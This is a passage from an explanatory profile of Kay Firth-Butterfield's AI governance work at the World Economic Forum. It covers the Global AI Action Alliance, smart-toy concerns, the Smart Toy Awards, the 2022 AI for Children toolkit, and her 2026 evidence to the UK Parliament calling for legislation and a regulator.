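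The McGovern Foundation funded the alliance with $500,000 from a $40 million programme for AI and data projects, VentureBeat reported. That is about $5,000 for each founding member, and less than the largest partners can pay the Forum in a year. It was enough for a small staff and some meetings, so the members would have to do most of the work.

IBM made the most specific offer. It promised to "open source" its approach to AI ethics by sharing its methods, the structure of its internal review system and consulting expertise. Smaller organisations might well have found this useful, since IBM's ethics board had experience of real decisions. It would also have helped to make the methods of IBM, which sells consulting, the model for others.

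Dhar told VentureBeat that the foundation put shared decision-making ahead of "corralling the behavior of tech companies", and argued that bringing powerful and marginalised people together in the alliance would change the balance of power between them. That could happen if the marginalised people had a real say over what the companies did afterwards. But the Forum's launch briefing set no obligations, targets or deadlines for members, so a company could take part without changing what it did.

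Krishna wanted governments to regulate low-risk uses of AI lightly and high-risk uses more strictly. He expected the alliance to help governments and businesses judge how risky a use was. Firth-Butterfield argued for the alliance because she thought the public would trust and accept AI only if it was governed well.

### What came of the alliance?

At the launch, Dhar reasonably proposed judging the alliance by whether its members developed concrete projects together in the first year. It is hard to say whether they did, because little of the alliance's later work is easy to trace. The Forum announced the executive toolkit almost exactly a year later without mentioning the alliance, although responsible use of AI by companies was central to both. Members may have exchanged methods privately, and some of that may have done good, but an alliance created to spread proven practices should be able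 to point to a few that it spread.

On 15 June 2023, two months after Firth-Butterfield left, the Forum launched the AI Governance Alliance to deal with generative AI, which produces text, images and other material. World Economic Forum (2023) set three priorities: safe systems, sustainable uses, and resilient governance and regulation. It called the initiative an expansion of "the existing framework" but didn't name the 2021 alliance, so it is unclear whether members, money or unfinished projects carried over. The new alliance kept the multistakeholder approach and the support of the Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution, and IBM again backed it. Apart from the Forum's own managing director, everyone quoted in the announcement came from Microsoft, Google, Meta or IBM. When the alliance published its first reports in January 2024, ministers or officials in the United Arab Emirates and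 Rwanda also gave statements of support (World Economic Forum, 2024).

The Forum now calls the Global AI Action Alliance the AI Global Alliance and runs it from a Centre for AI Excellence. It has grown well beyond the hundred or so organisations it had in 2021, though the Forum's figures disagree. The World Economic Forum's *AI Global Alliance* lists more than 1,200 individual members and 600 organisations, while the World Economic Forum's *About the AI Global Alliance* lists 603 members from more than 500 organisations. Its output is much easier to find than its predecessor's. It published over a dozen reports between October 2024 and June 2026, including two on how to evaluate, authorise and govern AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence. Only two of the seven workstreams in the World Economic Forum's *Initiatives* are mainly about governance, one on regulation and one on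 advanced systems. The other five cover the spread of AI through industry, companies organised around AI, successful business uses, regional competitiveness and energy.

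## How did Firth-Butterfield think AI should be governed, and why were children a special case?

Firth-Butterfield gave the clearest account of her views in her interview with Business Insider in August 2018, less than a year into the job. She began with the benefits, saying AI could tailor lessons to each pupil, cut industry's energy use and help farmers work out how much water or fertiliser a field needed. She feared that the public would lose trust in the technology and miss out on these benefits because nobody had put in "the ethical underpinnings" to show that it was safe.

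She therefore thought AI needed rules, mostly in the form of standards rather than laws. Governments and industries could write standards faster than legislatures could pass statutes, and could change them more easily as the technology developed. Governments' purchasing power would give the standards some force, which was also the idea behind the procurement guidelines. The standards would cover bias, privacy, transparency and legal responsibility for harm. She wanted formal regulation mainly to protect the most vulnerable, and named children, disabled people and the elderly.

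Legal responsibility does not fit well on that list. A contract can settle whether the buyer or the supplier pays when a system fails, but a rejected loan applicant is not a party to it and may need a court. Firth-Butterfield herself used lending as an example, warning that software could perpetuate American lenders' long history of refusing home loans to black people. Discrimination law would probably help a rejected applicant more than a voluntary standard would, provided the applicant found out what the software had done.

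Earlier that year she had described the Forum's work more as a first step towards legislation. In a February interview with The Innovator, *Keeping An Eye On AI* (2018), she called the Forum's method of jointly designing and piloting rules the ideal way to create "useful legislation" in one country, which others could then adopt. By August she was arguing that standards would usually be better than legislation.

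### Why would a company follow a standard that nobody enforces?

Firth-Butterfield looked mainly to customers to insist on well-designed AI. She told The Innovator that companies outside the technology industry would do most to spread good or bad AI, because they would use more and more of it. If they set standards for the AI they bought or built, good design would spread faster. She thought each company would need a "chief values officer" to supervise this, probably with an ethics panel that looked at every product at the earliest stage.

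In *Impact of Artificial Intelligence and Business Concerns*, an interview from about 2019 with WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, she gave a longer list of pressures, this time speaking for the Forum. It included social norms, certification, private incentives, professional bodies, industry agreements and contracts. Contracts differ from most of the others because a customer can sue a supplier that breaks one. A large buyer can therefore make a voluntary standard binding on its suppliers by writing it into their contracts.

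She also appealed to companies' self-interest. As a member of an expert panel for MIT Sloan Management Review, she argued that companies using AI irresponsibly would face lawsuits, lost customers or lower profits. But lawsuits depend on law, and customers leave only if they discover the harm. Her case for standards therefore relied more on the legal system than the contrast between standards and statutes suggests.

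Another objection was that nobody could agree on whose ethics the standards should express. Firth-Butterfield replied in her 2020 podcast with MIT Sloan Management Review, where she said her team had looked at more than 190 sets of AI principles from around the world and found about ten themes common to all of them, such as safety, accountability and transparency. That is a decent reply to the claim that people's values are too different, though agreeing that AI should be transparent is much easier than agreeing on what a company must disclose.

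In the same podcast she called AI "less susceptible to regulation", but expected Europe to regulate high-risk uses such as facial recognition and hiring. For many other uses, she thought businesses mostly needed guidance. She had also begun to worry about people trusting AI too much, such as judges who relied on software when sentencing criminals. This worry complicates the argument from trust, because a company can win people's trust with good marketing, so governance has to make sure the system is trustworthy.

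### The toy that records a childhood

Almost none of these pressures works well for a small child. The child uses the product but somebody else buys it, and a four-year-old cannot read a privacy policy or complain to a regulator. Firth-Butterfield repeatedly used the example of AI toys. She told Business Insider that a toy, or a succession of them, might collect everything a child said from their first words until adulthood.

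She went much further in the WIPO interview, asking who would own the toy's recordings and whether a company could sell them. The microphone would also pick up parents and visiting friends, who had not agreed to be recorded. A doll that said it was cold might prompt a child to ask for a coat for it, and she wondered whether that counted as advertising, which many countries ban when it is aimed at children. She also worried that a toy with its own story would leave the child less to imagine, and that a child with several devices that never disagreed with them might find other children harder to deal with.

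Some of this was speculation, but surveillance was already a practical worry. Germany banned an early AI toy over surveillance concerns in 2017, according to The Innovator's *Is Your Company Ready For Generation AI?* (February 2021).

Firth-Butterfield did not want to keep AI away from children. She thought personalised teaching could be enormously valuable, and that children who would later work with robots might benefit from growing up with them. She still held this view in early 2024, when she told TIME that AI should not be banned from toys or classrooms, although teachers had to stay in charge.

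The Forum and UNICEF, the UN children's agency, took up the subject in a project called Generation AI. Its first workshop, in May 2018, was about smart toys and home devices. Kochi, Bernstein and Ghei (2018), in *Generation AI*, list the five solutions that the group found most compelling:

- children should own their data, and companies should return and delete it when a child stops using the product;
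- families should have a right to see the data a company holds about them;
- standards bodies such as the IEEE should write global standards;
- somebody should enforce those standards;
- the law should impose a duty of care covering the problems these devices cause.

This fits Firth-Butterfield's exception for the vulnerable well, because the group wanted enforcement and a legal duty as well as standards. Participants in a second workshop in November 2018 also discussed new laws, along with milder measures such as child-friendliness ratings and symbols that would explain a product to a child. The Forum's later products for families look much more like the ratings and symbols than the duty of care, which is unsurprising because the Forum could design a symbol itself but needed a legislature to create a duty.

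UNICEF also wrote its own policy guidance on AI for children. The draft, UNICEF (2020), names Firth-Butterfield and two Forum colleagues among its contributors. Scotland formally adopted the guidance in its AI strategy of March 2021, according to an interview in the Saudi Gazette.

### The Smart Toy Awards

The Forum's next idea was to give awards to good toys, which would make the benefit of developing trusted technology visible. Seth Bergeson, a fellow from the consulting firm PwC who led Generation AI, told The Innovator that developing such technology could give companies a competitive advantage.

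At the first ceremony, on 22 May 2021, Firth-Butterfield said that without responsible design a smart toy could be "a creepy surveillance tool" instead of a child's best friend. Tedeneke (2021), in *Smart Toy Awards announce AI-powered toy winners*, reports that 47 companies from 20 countries entered. Children tested the shortlisted toys, and a committee under the musician will.i.am judged them on four things:

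- how well the toy protected privacy and resisted hacking;
- whether disabled children, and children from other cultures or with other languages, could use it;
- whether the benefits of using AI outweighed the risks, and how the maker explained the AI to families;
- whether it suited the child's age and encouraged healthy play.

These criteria were sensible and went well beyond data protection. The eight winners included a robot companion for autistic children, a toy train that teaches coding and a board game about AI. LEGO, then one of Generation AI's main corporate partners, won the innovation award for a music-video toy. A prize meant to help parents decide whom to trust would have been better without this overlap, though it doesn't mean the judges favoured LEGO.

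An award also can't do much about the worst products, because their makers have no reason to enter. Will.i.am seems to have recognized the limits of a prize, since he used the ceremony to call for "regulations and governance" of smart toys.

The Forum held the awards again in 2022 with the Dubai Future Foundation, and winners could put a badge on their products. The Forum's *Why AI companies should develop child-friendly toys and how to incentivize them* (2022) presents the awards as an addition to law, with the badge rewarding companies that exceeded the legal minimum. It lists American rules on children's privacy, European rules on cybersecurity, and the EU's planned AI Act, which would ban toys that exploited children.

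### What the 2022 toolkit asked for

On 29 March 2022 the Forum published a toolkit, World Economic Forum's *Artificial Intelligence for Children* (2022), about nine months later than it had planned. It has separate sections for executives, product teams and parents, and a proposed label for products. Its five principles spell the word FIRST:

- **Fair.** Companies should avoid bias and harm, and accept that they owe children more care than they owe adults.
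- **Inclusive.** The product should work equally well for children of different cultures and abilities, and a varied group should test it. Designers should also avoid making a child feel left out.
- **Responsible.** The product should reflect current research on how children learn and develop. The team should start by asking whether it has the expertise to judge the risks.
- **Safe.** The company should protect data, disclose how it collects and uses it, and let families opt out and have it erased.
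- **Transparent.** The company should explain in plain language why the product uses AI and how it works, admit its limitations, and welcome audits.

In its advice on safety, the World Economic Forum pointed out that children are impulsive, bad at predicting consequences and slow to notice manipulation, and may not want to limit their screen time or spending. It concluded that product teams should see themselves as allies of the child's parents. Many teams would like to, but a company that earns more when children play longer or buy more has a reason to work against the parents, and the principle includes no way to resolve that conflict.

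Executives got a five-step checklist: learn their legal duties, hire a varied team that included child development experts, train it, share their expertise with people writing rules, and support labelling. They were also expected to accept internal oversight and, "if possible", external oversight, and to report publicly on their compliance. For legal duties, the World Economic Forum referred them to an engineers' code of ethics, UNICEF's guidance and its own publications. These are all voluntary, so a toy company's lawyer would have needed other sources to find out what the law required.

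The label was the most original proposal. It would give six categories of information, both on the box and online through a QR code. Examples in the executives' checklist include the right age for the product and whether it uses a camera and microphone. The label would also tell families how they could increase their privacy. The World Economic Forum compared it to the nutritional information on food.

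Like a nutrition label, the Forum's label could tell a parent with a minute or two in a shop what they need to know, such as that a toy has a microphone. But many countries require food companies to print nutritional information, and a laboratory can check it. The Forum only "encouraged" companies to use its label, and each company would have described its own product. Checking a claim about how a toy's maker uses recordings would require access to the maker's systems. The toy's software might also change after the family bought it, although the company could update an online version of the label.

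In its guide for parents, the World Economic Forum explained that AI products collect images, video and patterns of use, and may keep information a family would prefer they didn't. It wanted parents to weigh this against the benefits before buying. This is reasonable advice, but it gives parents a lot of responsibility, and a parent who refuses to buy a toy that listens can't control the one at a friend's house.

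There is little public evidence that companies used the toolkit. AI4Europe's *Artificial Intelligence for children* lists it as self-paced learning material, which suggests that somebody found it useful for teaching but doesn't show whether it was applied to toys. When Firth-Butterfield recommended labels to the British Parliament in January 2026, she gave the Smart Toy Awards badge as her example and didn't mention the toolkit's label.

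Others have since continued the work on children. In March 2025 the 5Rights Foundation (2025), a children's digital rights charity, published a design code for AI, drawing on children's opinions and on experts in law, education and engineering standards. In July 2026 children's rights were a headline subject at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, where the UN secretary-general said that "no child should be a guinea pig for unregulated AI", as UNICEF's *From principles to practice* (2026) reports. Concern had also spread from devices that record children to children's relationships with chatbots, which a label disclosing a microphone would do little to address. Firth-Butterfield told Parliament about a settlement between the chatbot company Character.AI, Google and the parent of a child who had apparently killed himself because of a relationship with a chatbot. Years earlier,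 she had asked what devices that always agreed with children might do to them.

### From standards to a regulator

Firth-Butterfield's last weeks at the Forum coincided with the rush of interest in generative AI. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published a letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. *AI leaders call for pause in systems training* (Firth-Butterfield, 2023), a monthly news round-up for the Forum, described the letter and OpenAI's apparent response without giving an opinion. It is unclear whether she signed the letter. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (Future of Life Institute, 2023) does not list her among the prominent signatories, but they are only a small sample of the 27,565 people who had signed by 5 May.

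After leaving the Forum, she ran her consultancy and spoke for herself. She told TIME in 2024 that she was "not an AI pessimist". Her concerns had become more practical, such as hospitals without clear guidelines on how staff could use ChatGPT, and uncertainty about who was liable when a patient came to harm. By 2025 she was also talking about superintelligence. She told the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that OpenAI and Google were trying to build it, and she thought the public and elected governments should decide whether that happened. She had earlier wanted to rely mainly on standards, but purchasing guidelines could not make that decision.

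Her book, *Coexisting with AI: Work, Love and Play in a Changing World*, came out on 13 January 2026. It follows Shakespeare's seven ages of man, from smart toys in infancy to robot carers in old age, with chapters in between on education, love, war, justice and business. In The Innovator's *Kay Firth-Butterfield On AI*, she said she wanted the book to be an easy introduction for employees, customers and citizens. In the chapter on war, she argues for a new Geneva Convention to cover autonomous weapons.

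Trust was still central to her thinking, but her 2018 prediction had not quite held. People had taken up generative AI very quickly without the governance she thought they would need first. She acknowledged this in *Orwell expert puts AI ethics on world stage* (2026), an article in her local newspaper in Vermont, the Addison Independent, where she described poor understanding of AI alongside "widespread adoption". She did see distrust at work, where executives asked her why their staff weren't using the AI they had bought. Her explanation was that employees didn't trust AI, and didn't trust their bosses not to sack them.

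Firth-Butterfield's remedy was training, which her firm provides. Training would help people who misunderstand the technology, but it would do much less for those who understand it and are right to worry about their jobs. In 2018 she herself had warned that AI would destroy jobs too quickly for society to adjust as it had in earlier industrial revolutions.

She also argued that AI's mistakes were getting into companies' records, where staff or other AI systems would later treat them as facts. This is a serious problem for a hospital or a court. Her claims about how often AI makes mistakes were weaker. She said that models hallucinate, or make things up, "up to 60%" of the time, and told Parliament that the rate does not fall as they improve. The rate depends heavily on the model and the task, and newer models make fewer factual errors on many tasks.

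The clearest change came in that evidence to Parliament, on 14 January 2026. Asked who should be responsible for rules on disclosing the use of AI, Firth-Butterfield said that Britain would need "legislation, a regulator and an ombudsman", though she admitted she was probably clutching at straws. According to the transcript, Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2026), she also wanted:

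- developers of the large general-purpose models to answer for the damage they cause, and to owe a duty of care;
- organisations to tell people when they use AI, because people who don't know can't seek a remedy;
- regulators with the power to investigate and fine where human rights are at stake;
- possibly compulsory insurance, which would make actuaries price the risks and might be the fastest way of "slowing down" while society considered human rights.

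She still recommended voluntary measures such as ethics boards, good procurement, and labels like those on food. In 2018 she had expected standards to be the main way of governing AI, and in 2020 she had stressed that companies generally wanted to do the right thing. Now she wanted law behind the standards. She cited people's recent use of Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, to make sexualised images as evidence that humanity "does not behave humanely without help from laws and regulations".

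Her earlier exception for people who couldn't protect themselves may explain much of the change. In 2018 she wanted formal law for them, and she mostly meant children, disabled people and the elderly. In 2026 she said a regulator was needed because the population as a whole did not understand what its future with AI looked like. If that means most adults can't protect themselves either, her 2018 argument for formal law applies to nearly everyone.

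The committee agreed with her about legislation. Its report of 14 September 2026 said that Britain needed an AI bill to protect human rights, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*. The government let the deadline for a reply pass without making any commitments.
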